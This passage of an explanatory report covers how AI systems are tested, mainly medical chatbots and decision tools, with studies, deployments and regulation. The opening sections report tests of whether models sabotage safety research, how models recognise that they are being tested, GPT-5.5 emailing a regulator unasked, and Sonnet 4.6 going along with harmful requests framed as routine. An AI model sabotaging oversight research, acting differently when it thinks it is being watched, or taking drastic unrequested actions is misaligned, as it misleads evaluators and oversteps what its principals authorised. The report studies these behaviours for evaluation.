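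None of the four models clearly sabotaged the research. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but the researchers judged all those they reviewed to be false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this possibility, but the team could not read its reasoning. Models that mentioned a test often went on to work as if the situation were real.

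Two things weaken the finding of no sabotage. Both newer Claude models often refused the safety research outright, and a refusal gives little evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged the work. The model running the simulation could also rewind a conversation when the tested model became suspicious, so counting only the final version of each conversation understates how often this happened. The researchers therefore reported several counts. They also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when very confident of not being caught, which is the kind of trigger in Srivastava's proof.

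In later tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously sabotage safety research either, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed their behaviour. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts, who were divided on whether such staged temptations provide any meaningful evidence.

Unlike the OpenAI simulation, these tests can cover a use that may not exist yet, but they cannot estimate how often anything will happen in it. Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts against real traffic a few months later. Nobody can make that check for research sabotage until a company has given a model research work to do, and perhaps not even then, since successful sabotage may go unnoticed. A developer needs both methods, and if one finds no problems, the developer should not present that result as covering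 what the other tests.

### Making written scenarios harder to recognise

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to make Petri's simulations more convincing. In the first, the simulator drafts several versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises them, the simulator revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. In the second, the tested model runs in the same software as deployed coding agents, so its instructions and tools match those of the real product.

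Realism was measured by showing the tested model a simulated transcript and a real one and asking which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time.

| Tested model | Standard Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

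The real agent software raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21% on coding tasks but left every other model at 3% or below. Using both methods worked better than using either alone. All these figures are well below 50%. The newer Claude model was much harder to convince than the older one. The improvement may also be slightly overstated, because copies of the same model helped to write the scenarios and then judged them.

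More realism also changed what the tests measured. The revised scenarios were longer and subtler, and some drifted from the behaviour they were supposed to test. This was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms took the test's purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In the standard scenarios, GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator after a blunt order to ignore wrongdoing. The realistic versions seldom contained such an order, and GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell.

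Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, looked safer in the standard scenarios than it was. It refused harmful requests when those scenarios stated them openly, but it often went along with similar requests when the realistic scenarios made the harm part of routine work, sometimes after its own reasoning had identified the problem.

Whether an evaluator with a fixed budget should spend it on realism or on longer audits with many branches depends on the claim they want to support. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on longer standard audits with many branches, they found more worrying behaviour in the worst branch, but the conversations were less realistic. Such audits are a good way to show that a model can misbehave. To support a claim that it seldom does, the evaluator would do better to spend the money on realism, and should report how often the model could still tell the scenarios from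 real use.

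## Checking whether results carry over to real users

A test can correctly measure how a system performs on the test cases and still mislead people about how it will perform in use. The retinal model that worked on good photographs failed in the Thai hospital because of the lighting. Five kinds of difference between the test and real use can cause this problem, and each needs its own check.

| What differs in use | How a sound result stops applying | What would reveal it |
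|---|---|---|
| Users | The testers describe symptoms clearly, but patients do not, or patients misread the reply | Have people from the intended population use the product, alongside a comparison group without it |
| Information | The test supplied facts that users leave out | Give the system the same case in full, in part, and through a user |
| Workflow | The advice arrives too late, or staff cannot act on it | Record when each output appears and what staff do next |
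| Population | Users have other illnesses, or the same ones at other rates | Repeat the test on cases from the new site and report results by group |
| Product | The developer has changed the model or its instructions | Rerun a fixed set of scenarios on the exact version in use |

Some of these checks don't need users. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message and checked whether models noticed. GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed three-month plan for a woman with postpartum depression whose request had stopped mid-sentence. In an emergency case, Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised that the message was incomplete but answered anyway. Only three of Claude Opus 4.8's 50 answers scored low, and none of the three was a confident answer to a medical question with facts missing. This is an easy way to find an overconfident model, but real users leave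 out whatever they don't realise is important, which is harder to imitate than a message cut in half.

Missing information can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote the ChatGPT Health vignettes in a patient's style. Graders recorded 103 under-triage and 94 over-triage judgements when the vignettes gave only symptoms, compared with 34 under-triage and 76 over-triage judgements when they included measurements. An evaluator who tested only the vignettes with measurements would expect a cautious product, and could be wrong about users who have no thermometer or blood test.

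### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the study Ranji described, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave the same ten cases to language models and to people using those models. The models did worse once real people supplied the information. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. In one case, a 20-year-old student develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted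 site such as the National Health Service website. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
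| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The control group did so in 47%, significantly more often than the people with AI, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

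The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy the users lost. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so an answer that named more conditions had a better chance of being counted as correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering the same question may well have named more.

The gap was much smaller for the level of care, which matters more to a patient's safety. The models alone chose the right level in only 56.3% of cases, so even if every participant had passed on every fact and followed the model's advice exactly, about 44% would still have chosen the wrong one. The study is therefore evidence of a problem with these models' triage as well as with how people use them.

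### Where the information was lost

The table shows two separate losses. Each model named a relevant condition less often when a participant described the case than when the model read the case itself. Participants' final answers then named a relevant condition less often than the models' replies did, and this second loss was at least as large as the first for all three models. With Command R+, the first loss was about 18 percentage points and the second was at least 38.

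To see how this happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half the mistakes appeared to be user error. The count of 16 is a slightly different measure, since it includes every conversation with an incomplete first message, whether or not it ended in a mistake.

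The models also made errors of their own. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. Two others focused on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

Two participants described the student's headache to GPT-4o in similar words, but only the second said that it came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists sensitivity to slight changes in wording among the study's main findings. However, the model was right to treat the sudden onset as important. It was wrong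 to reassure the first participant, who had reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, without asking how the headache had started.

Participants failed to pick out some of the correct conditions the models suggested, partly because much of the advice was poor. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these suggestions were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were on the list, barely better than if they had chosen from the model's suggestions at random. A reply that mentions the correct condition among several others may therefore pass a checklist but be of little use to the reader.

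### Exam questions and simulated users

Bean and colleagues also asked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with them. Several times, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users handled the matching case correctly. Some of the exam scores are imprecise, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned bleeding around the brain. That imprecision would by itself weaken any relationship, but it can't explain gaps of 60 points.

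The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, nearly twice the human rate, and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. They also behaved far more uniformly than the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

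The simulation hardly showed which cases were hard for real users, though it could have done so even if its scores were always 20 points too high. For the level of care, a score 10 points higher among simulated users corresponded to one only 2 to 3 points higher among real users. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. Each estimate is based on ten cases and has a wide margin of error. The simulator was also basic, without the structured profiles or communication noise that later researchers have added, so the result is stronger evidence against simple simulated users than against the whole approach.

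### Limits of the study

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. They call their results a lower bound on performance, but add that gains on medical benchmarks may not carry over to users. Their data give some support for this concern, because Command R+ was the weakest model at naming conditions on its own but named a relevant one most often in conversation, although that lead could be chance.

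The participants were paid £2.25 to act out invented health concerns, and they had no pain to describe and nothing to fear from a wrong answer. A person with real gallstones knows where it hurts without looking it up, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) asked whether people have the same difficulty with their own health concerns as with invented ones. The control group was acting too, so the comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the absolute percentages.

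Ten cases is also a very small sample. The 600 responses in each group make the averages for these cases fairly precise, but they are much weaker evidence about other illnesses, for the same reason that 64 responses about two emergencies were worth about three. Most of the ten cases were common conditions, and people might depend more on a model when the illness is unfamiliar.

### Later and related studies

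A smaller German trial helps to separate the two losses. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues showed people a vignette and asked what they would do, then asked again after showing them advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a conventional symptom checker. The researchers had entered the whole vignette themselves, so no details could be lost before reaching the tool. Accuracy still barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada, so people can evidently benefit from good advice in this format. The trial doesn't show whether Ada's advice was more accurate or just easier to follow, and it took place in March 2024, so it doesn't test newer models.

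Google has run a much larger study with people's own symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) recruited Fitbit users between June 2025 and April 2026, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation with a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four began by asking the user questions, either from a standard medical history or chosen by the model. All four were significantly more accurate than the user-led version, by about 28% on average, which supports the Oxford finding that users leave out information needed for an accurate answer. It also suggests that developers can improve accuracy by having the system ask questions first, without waiting for a better model.

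Overall, the system's first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis for 77.7% of people. This is more comparable to the 66–73% of Oxford conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition than to the 34.5% of participants who named one, because Breda and colleagues scored the model's list and did not test what users concluded from it. Their study therefore did not measure the larger of Oxford's two losses, the drop from what models mentioned to what participants named. It also had no group without AI.

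Another weakness of the accuracy figures is that they cover only the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. People who recovered at home or were wrongly reassured by the system would be less likely to have one. The comparison with board-certified clinicians covers only the step after the interview, because the clinicians read transcripts of the AI's interviews and could not ask questions themselves. Breda and colleagues nevertheless describe the system's end-to-end performance as superior to that of the clinicians.

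The study includes a good check of whether its results hold in a different population. The researchers repeated the test on 1,509 people from a general survey panel, whose mix of illnesses was quite different, and accuracy fell only from 77.7% to 72.6%.

Neither of these repeats the Oxford experiment with a current model. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the Oxford researchers argues that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Tests of newer models still find unreliable advice. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that in 42% of cases, GPT-5 gave both right and wrong recommendations when the same case was repeated. This is a fault in the model alone, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost when today's users consult the model in conversation.

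Two registered trials address that question more directly. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to the copy of its registration on Syfrah, participants in the AI group answered each question unaided, then consulted DeepSeek v3 or r1 and answered again. It has 12 vignettes for each of four levels of urgency, so it avoids Oxford's shortage of cases. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists a trial in Lahore that compares a standard chat interface with a structured one meant to address both incomplete descriptions and misread advice. These registrations give designs but no results, so there is still little evidence on current models with real users.

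### Doctors on paper and in the clinic

Medical researchers had faced the same problem when they used written cases to judge doctors. *Comparison of Vignettes, Standardized Patients, and Chart Abstraction* (Peabody et al., 2000) tested 20 physicians at two American clinics in three ways. Actors visited the physicians unannounced with one of eight cases and recorded what they did. Researchers scored the medical records of those visits, and the physicians answered written vignettes that matched the actors' cases exactly.

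The physicians did 76.2% of what guidelines and experts required, according to the actors' reports. Their vignette answers scored 71.0% and their records 65.6%. The vignettes were therefore closer to real practice than the records, presumably because busy doctors do not write down everything they do. This is a respectable result for a cheap method, and it held across both clinics and different levels of training.

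*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea and Pneumonia in Rural India* (Mohanan et al., 2015) reported a very different result. It studied 340 practitioners in the state of Bihar, most of them without formal medical training. When a vignette described a child with diarrhoea, 20.9% proposed a potentially harmful treatment, compared with 71.9% when an unannounced actor described such a child. Only 3.5% offered oral rehydration salts, the correct and widely available treatment, in the vignette, and nobody offered them to the actor.

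The practitioners' knowledge was poor, but their practice was much worse, so teaching them more would have addressed only part of the problem, and a vignette could not have revealed the rest. The American physicians did slightly better in the clinic than on paper. Because the gap changed direction between the two settings, an evaluator can't apply a standard discount to vignette scores. Both teams found the gap by giving the same people the same cases in two forms. Bean and colleagues did much the same when they gave each case to a model directly and through a participant.

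### The Epic sepsis model

Predictive software can fail to carry over to real use even when patients don't have to describe anything. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, offered a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 at ranking patients who developed sepsis above those who did not, where guessing scores 0.5.

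*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and at the alert threshold the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

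Timing accounts for much of the gap, though differences between hospitals and their patients may also contribute. When Wong and colleagues also counted risk scores from up to three hours after sepsis had begun, the result rose from 0.63 to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then staff may have ordered tests or started treatment, which would appear in the patient's record. A model can use these clues to score well without identifying cases that doctors don't already suspect.

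Differences in population matter even if the model's error rates are the same everywhere. At Michigan, it caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alert in 83% of other stays. Suppose both rates were the same at another hospital, but only 2% of its patients developed sepsis, compared with 7% at Michigan. Out of 10,000 stays, the model would correctly flag about 66 of the 200 with sepsis and wrongly flag about 1,670 others, so only about 4% of its alerts would be right. The hospital could learn this beforehand by running the model on its own past records, provided it counted only the scores available before anyone had acted.

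## Moving from tests to supervised use and monitoring

A hospital that has checked a model on its own past records still doesn't know how staff and patients will respond to the model's advice. Drug developers have a similar problem after laboratory and animal studies, so they test the drug on people in phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few people to look for harm and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in a larger group of patients, and in phase 3 they compare the drug with a placebo or the usual treatment in a large randomised trial. In phase 4, after approval, they watch for harms too rare to appear in the trials.

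AI developers can follow much the same sequence, with one extra stage. A hospital can run an AI system silently, so that it produces advice on live cases but nobody sees it. This isn't possible with a drug, which acts on anyone who takes it.

| Stage | Nearest drug stage | Question | Stop if | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Laboratory and animal studies | Does the system meet its claim on written and simulated cases? | It makes a serious error that needs repair | The upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit in the claim |
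| Silent running | None | Does it work on live data, and in time to be useful? | Its advice would have caused serious harm | Reviewers have checked a set number of live cases and found errors within the limit |
| Supervised use | Phases 1 and 2 | Can a few patients use it safely while someone is ready to step in? | Supervisors step in more often than the plan allows | A set number of patients have finished and outsiders have reviewed the data |
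| Controlled trial | Phase 3 | Are patients better off than without it? | An independent board sees signs of harm | The trial shows a benefit, or rules out a loss larger than the margin |
| Monitoring | Phase 4 | Does performance last, and do rare harms appear? | Harms or warning signs pass a set limit | Never, and a major update sends the system back to an earlier stage |

The evaluator should set numerical limits in the last two columns before each stage begins, because a team that has already seen good results will be tempted to choose limits that fit those results.

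### One hundred supervised conversations

A system that interviews patients can't run silently, because somebody has to answer its questions. Google tested AMIE, one such system, first with patient actors and then in supervised conversations with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 adults at a Boston clinic chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, who received a transcript.

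A physician watched every conversation on a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the conversation, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data before continuing.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations but spoke up in three cases, to ask about symptoms that might have meant an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

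One hundred conversations without a stop give an upper bound of about 3% on the stop rate, by the zero-failure rule. Counting the three remarks as failures would raise the bound to about 7.6%. The researchers also switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations, because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but treating the two versions as different systems leaves only 50 conversations for each and raises the bound to about 5.8%.

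These bounds apply only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients who were pregnant or had mental health complaints. Nobody in the study was sent to emergency care. If none of the 100 patients had an emergency, the study did not test whether AMIE can recognise one in a real patient, and the upper bound on its rate of missed emergencies is 100%. Supporting the example claim for a health assistant required at least 72 emergencies without a miss.

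Every patient in this single-arm study used AMIE. The study shows that supervised conversations are practical and acceptable to patients, but not whether patients fared better than they would have without AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, acknowledge that it supports no numerical claim about efficacy.

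Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's reasoning with the clinicians'. AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from records eight weeks later, for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. Evaluators who didn't know which list was whose found no significant difference in quality, though they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to argue or bring up theories from the internet.

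A sensible next study would keep the supervisors but admit patients before the clinic has screened out emergencies.

### From a safety audit to a randomised trial

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has taken one system through nearly every stage. The system, AI Consult, is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree.

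*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the early stages of Penda's clinical decision support tool. Penda's own staff audited 100 random cases from the first version and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess. Clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically.

Live use then exposed a fault that testing had missed. When many clinicians used the system at once, it became so slow that its advice could arrive after they had made their decisions. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

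Penda also ran the system silently for clinicians who did not have access to it, as a comparison group. Its main measure was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. After a month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts, although Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good. Penda responded with coaching and feedback, and the share fell substantially. Without the silent group, Penda might have credited the tool with corrections that clinicians make anyway.

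The main study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025, with about half of the clinicians randomly assigned to use the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Combined with the absolute differences that Korom and colleagues report, these reductions imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in roughly 55% without it and 48% with it.

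This is a worthwhile improvement, but the physicians judged only the written record. A tool that prompts clinicians to write more may improve the record more than it improves the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

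A separate trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), measured what happened to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They counted a treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

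Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. The trial was designed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

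Together, the two studies provide good evidence that the tool improves clinical records and the decisions written in them, but no clear evidence yet that it improves patients' health.

In the trial, expert physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts and judged 31 to be somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 to be clearly so. An audit of 99 cases has about a one-in-three chance of missing a problem that occurs in 1.1% of cases. The earlier audit covered a different version and was not limited to red alerts, so its results aren't directly comparable, but it was too small to rule out errors this rare.

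An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Altogether, 27 patients went to hospital and six died. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial.

### Independence after 250 patients in Utah

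In Utah, an AI system is supposed to gain independence after handling a set number of patients. Doctronic launched the service there in January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions. The system checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine's label and a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The list of approved medicines contains no controlled substances or lithium, but it includes blood thinners such as apixaban.

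The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of these measures. Under its written terms, the system can move to the second phase after 250 patients, whatever the reviews have found. The state can still add safeguards or end the agreement at any time.

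Even if the first phase produced no harmful approvals among 250 patients, it would be weak evidence that the system is safe. The upper bound on the rate of harmful approvals would still be about 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They disagreed with about one in 11 of the renewals that the system would have approved on its own.

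How much this matters depends on what the disagreements were about. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that no disagreement had been rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The analyses came from Doctronic. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation, though Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review.

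Some doctors wanted the pilot halted. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter to the state on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state replied the next day, and the pilot continued. In May, the state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records, which could show a test result or diagnosis that a patient forgets to mention.

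In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October the state's wider experiment included pilots by three other companies.

Utah's phases are a reasonable way to limit early harm, but moving to the next phase should depend on results. The state could, for example, require that outside physicians find no more than a set number of harmful approvals, and choose the number of patients to match the failure rate it is willing to accept.

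### What to count after release

Monitoring requires counting both the harms and the occasions on which harm could have occurred. Ten missed emergencies would be a terrible record for an assistant if there were 50 emergencies in total, and a good one if there were 5,000. A company can easily count its conversations, but to count the emergencies among them, it has to review a sample and find out what happened to those patients.

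Doctronic's monthly reports to the state include the numbers of approved and refused requests, which are useful denominators. The company must also report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but this count will probably be too low. A patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never connect the bleeding with a renewed prescription, and the hospital may not know that an AI system approved it.

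Follow-up can find some of these cases, but patients are hard to reach. In the study by Korom and colleagues, only about 39% of patients responded to the routine call eight days after their visit. If patients who got worse were less likely to answer, the results would look better than they were.

Reviewing a random sample doesn't depend on anyone reporting a problem, but it can be slow. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is harmful each month. Reviewers who check 5% of renewals would take 20 months on average to find a harmful one. They could find problems sooner by checking a larger share of renewals for risky medicines, such as blood thinners. They would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate of harmful renewals.

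Reporting delays also make new versions look safer than they are. Suppose each version of an assistant causes 20 harms a month, and users report half of them within the month and the rest later. At the end of its first month, a new version will have 10 reports, compared with 20 for a typical month of the old one. To compare them fairly, the company should count only the reports each version had received after the same length of time.

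Serious harms are rare and reported late, so monitors also need earlier warning signs, such as how often clinicians overrule the system, pharmacists query a renewal, or users return with the same complaint.

### Retesting after an update

The amount of retesting after an update should depend on what changed. A new underlying model can alter any answer, so the developer should repeat the offline tests and a period of silent or supervised use. After rewriting instructions or changing alert thresholds, the developer should rerun all the offline scenarios, since a change meant to fix one answer can spoil others. A new medicine or group of patients needs its own scenarios because the earlier tests did not cover it. The developer should also check speed when giving an unchanged system to many more users, as Penda discovered.

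A small retest can miss a large change in the failure rate. An evaluator needs about 2,300 separate cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. For a tool like AI Consult, a method that requires less physician review is to run the new version silently beside the old one on the same visits and have physicians review only the cases where the advice differs. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make. It also works less well for a chatbot, because the patient's next message responds to the old version's question, so the evaluator can compare only one reply at a time.

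Hospitals and other operators may not know when a supplier has changed the model. They can rerun a fixed set of scenarios every week to detect a change, and keep a second, private set to judge whether the new version is better or worse.

### Waymo's record and the closed freeway

Waymo's driverless cars have one of the longest monitoring records of any autonomous system. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse than people, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The result still depends on Waymo's choice of comparable drivers.

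On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

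The good record is compatible with the restriction because a car that drives into a closure without hitting anything isn't counted as an injury crash. Even a perfect crash record could hide the problem. The rate of this failure should be calculated from the number of closures the cars have encountered, which is far smaller than the number of miles they have driven. Several cars also made the same mistake, presumably because they run the same software. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, so a fault in one driver is weaker evidence of the same fault in another.

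California's response suited the evidence because it kept the cars out of the conditions in which they had failed and left the rest of the service running. Whether the cars return to freeways should depend on how they handle closures, first in simulation and then on the road with a safety driver. If they handled 300 varied closures without a mistake, the upper bound on their failure rate at closures would be about 1%.

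## Using the results in regulation

California could keep Waymo's cars off freeways because the state decides which driverless cars may use its roads. Few regulators have that much control over an AI product. Some approve products before sale, some only require developers to publish their tests, and some rely on outsiders to find violations.

| Regime | Who runs the tests | What evidence counts | What the regulator can reach | What a pass permits |
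|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN automated driving rules | The manufacturer, with checks by an approval authority | Simulation, track and road tests within a wider safety argument | Documents, audits and the vehicle itself | Approval of the vehicle type |
| US medical device review | The manufacturer | Performance studies for a stated use | The application, and inspections of the company | Sale for that use |
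| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, sometimes with an outside assessor | Technical documents and tests against preset thresholds | Documents and data, with source code as a last resort | Sale in the EU |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer and outside evaluators | Model evaluations, including deliberate attacks | Reports, and evaluations of its own | Nothing, as the Act has no approval step |
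| California's SB 53 | The developer | Whatever the developer's published framework describes | Public reports and confidential summaries | Nothing, as the law has no approval step |
| Paired testing | Outsiders posing as customers | Different treatment of matched applicants | Only what any customer sees | Nothing, but a failure can support a lawsuit |

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted twice on the same rules because its members belong to two different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote, which was unanimous. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement. Of the two, only the 1958 agreement has countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

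The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it would count the regulation as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties objected within six months. With 62 parties, 13 objections would stop it. Otherwise, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, although UN News reported in June that it would do so about a month after the vote.

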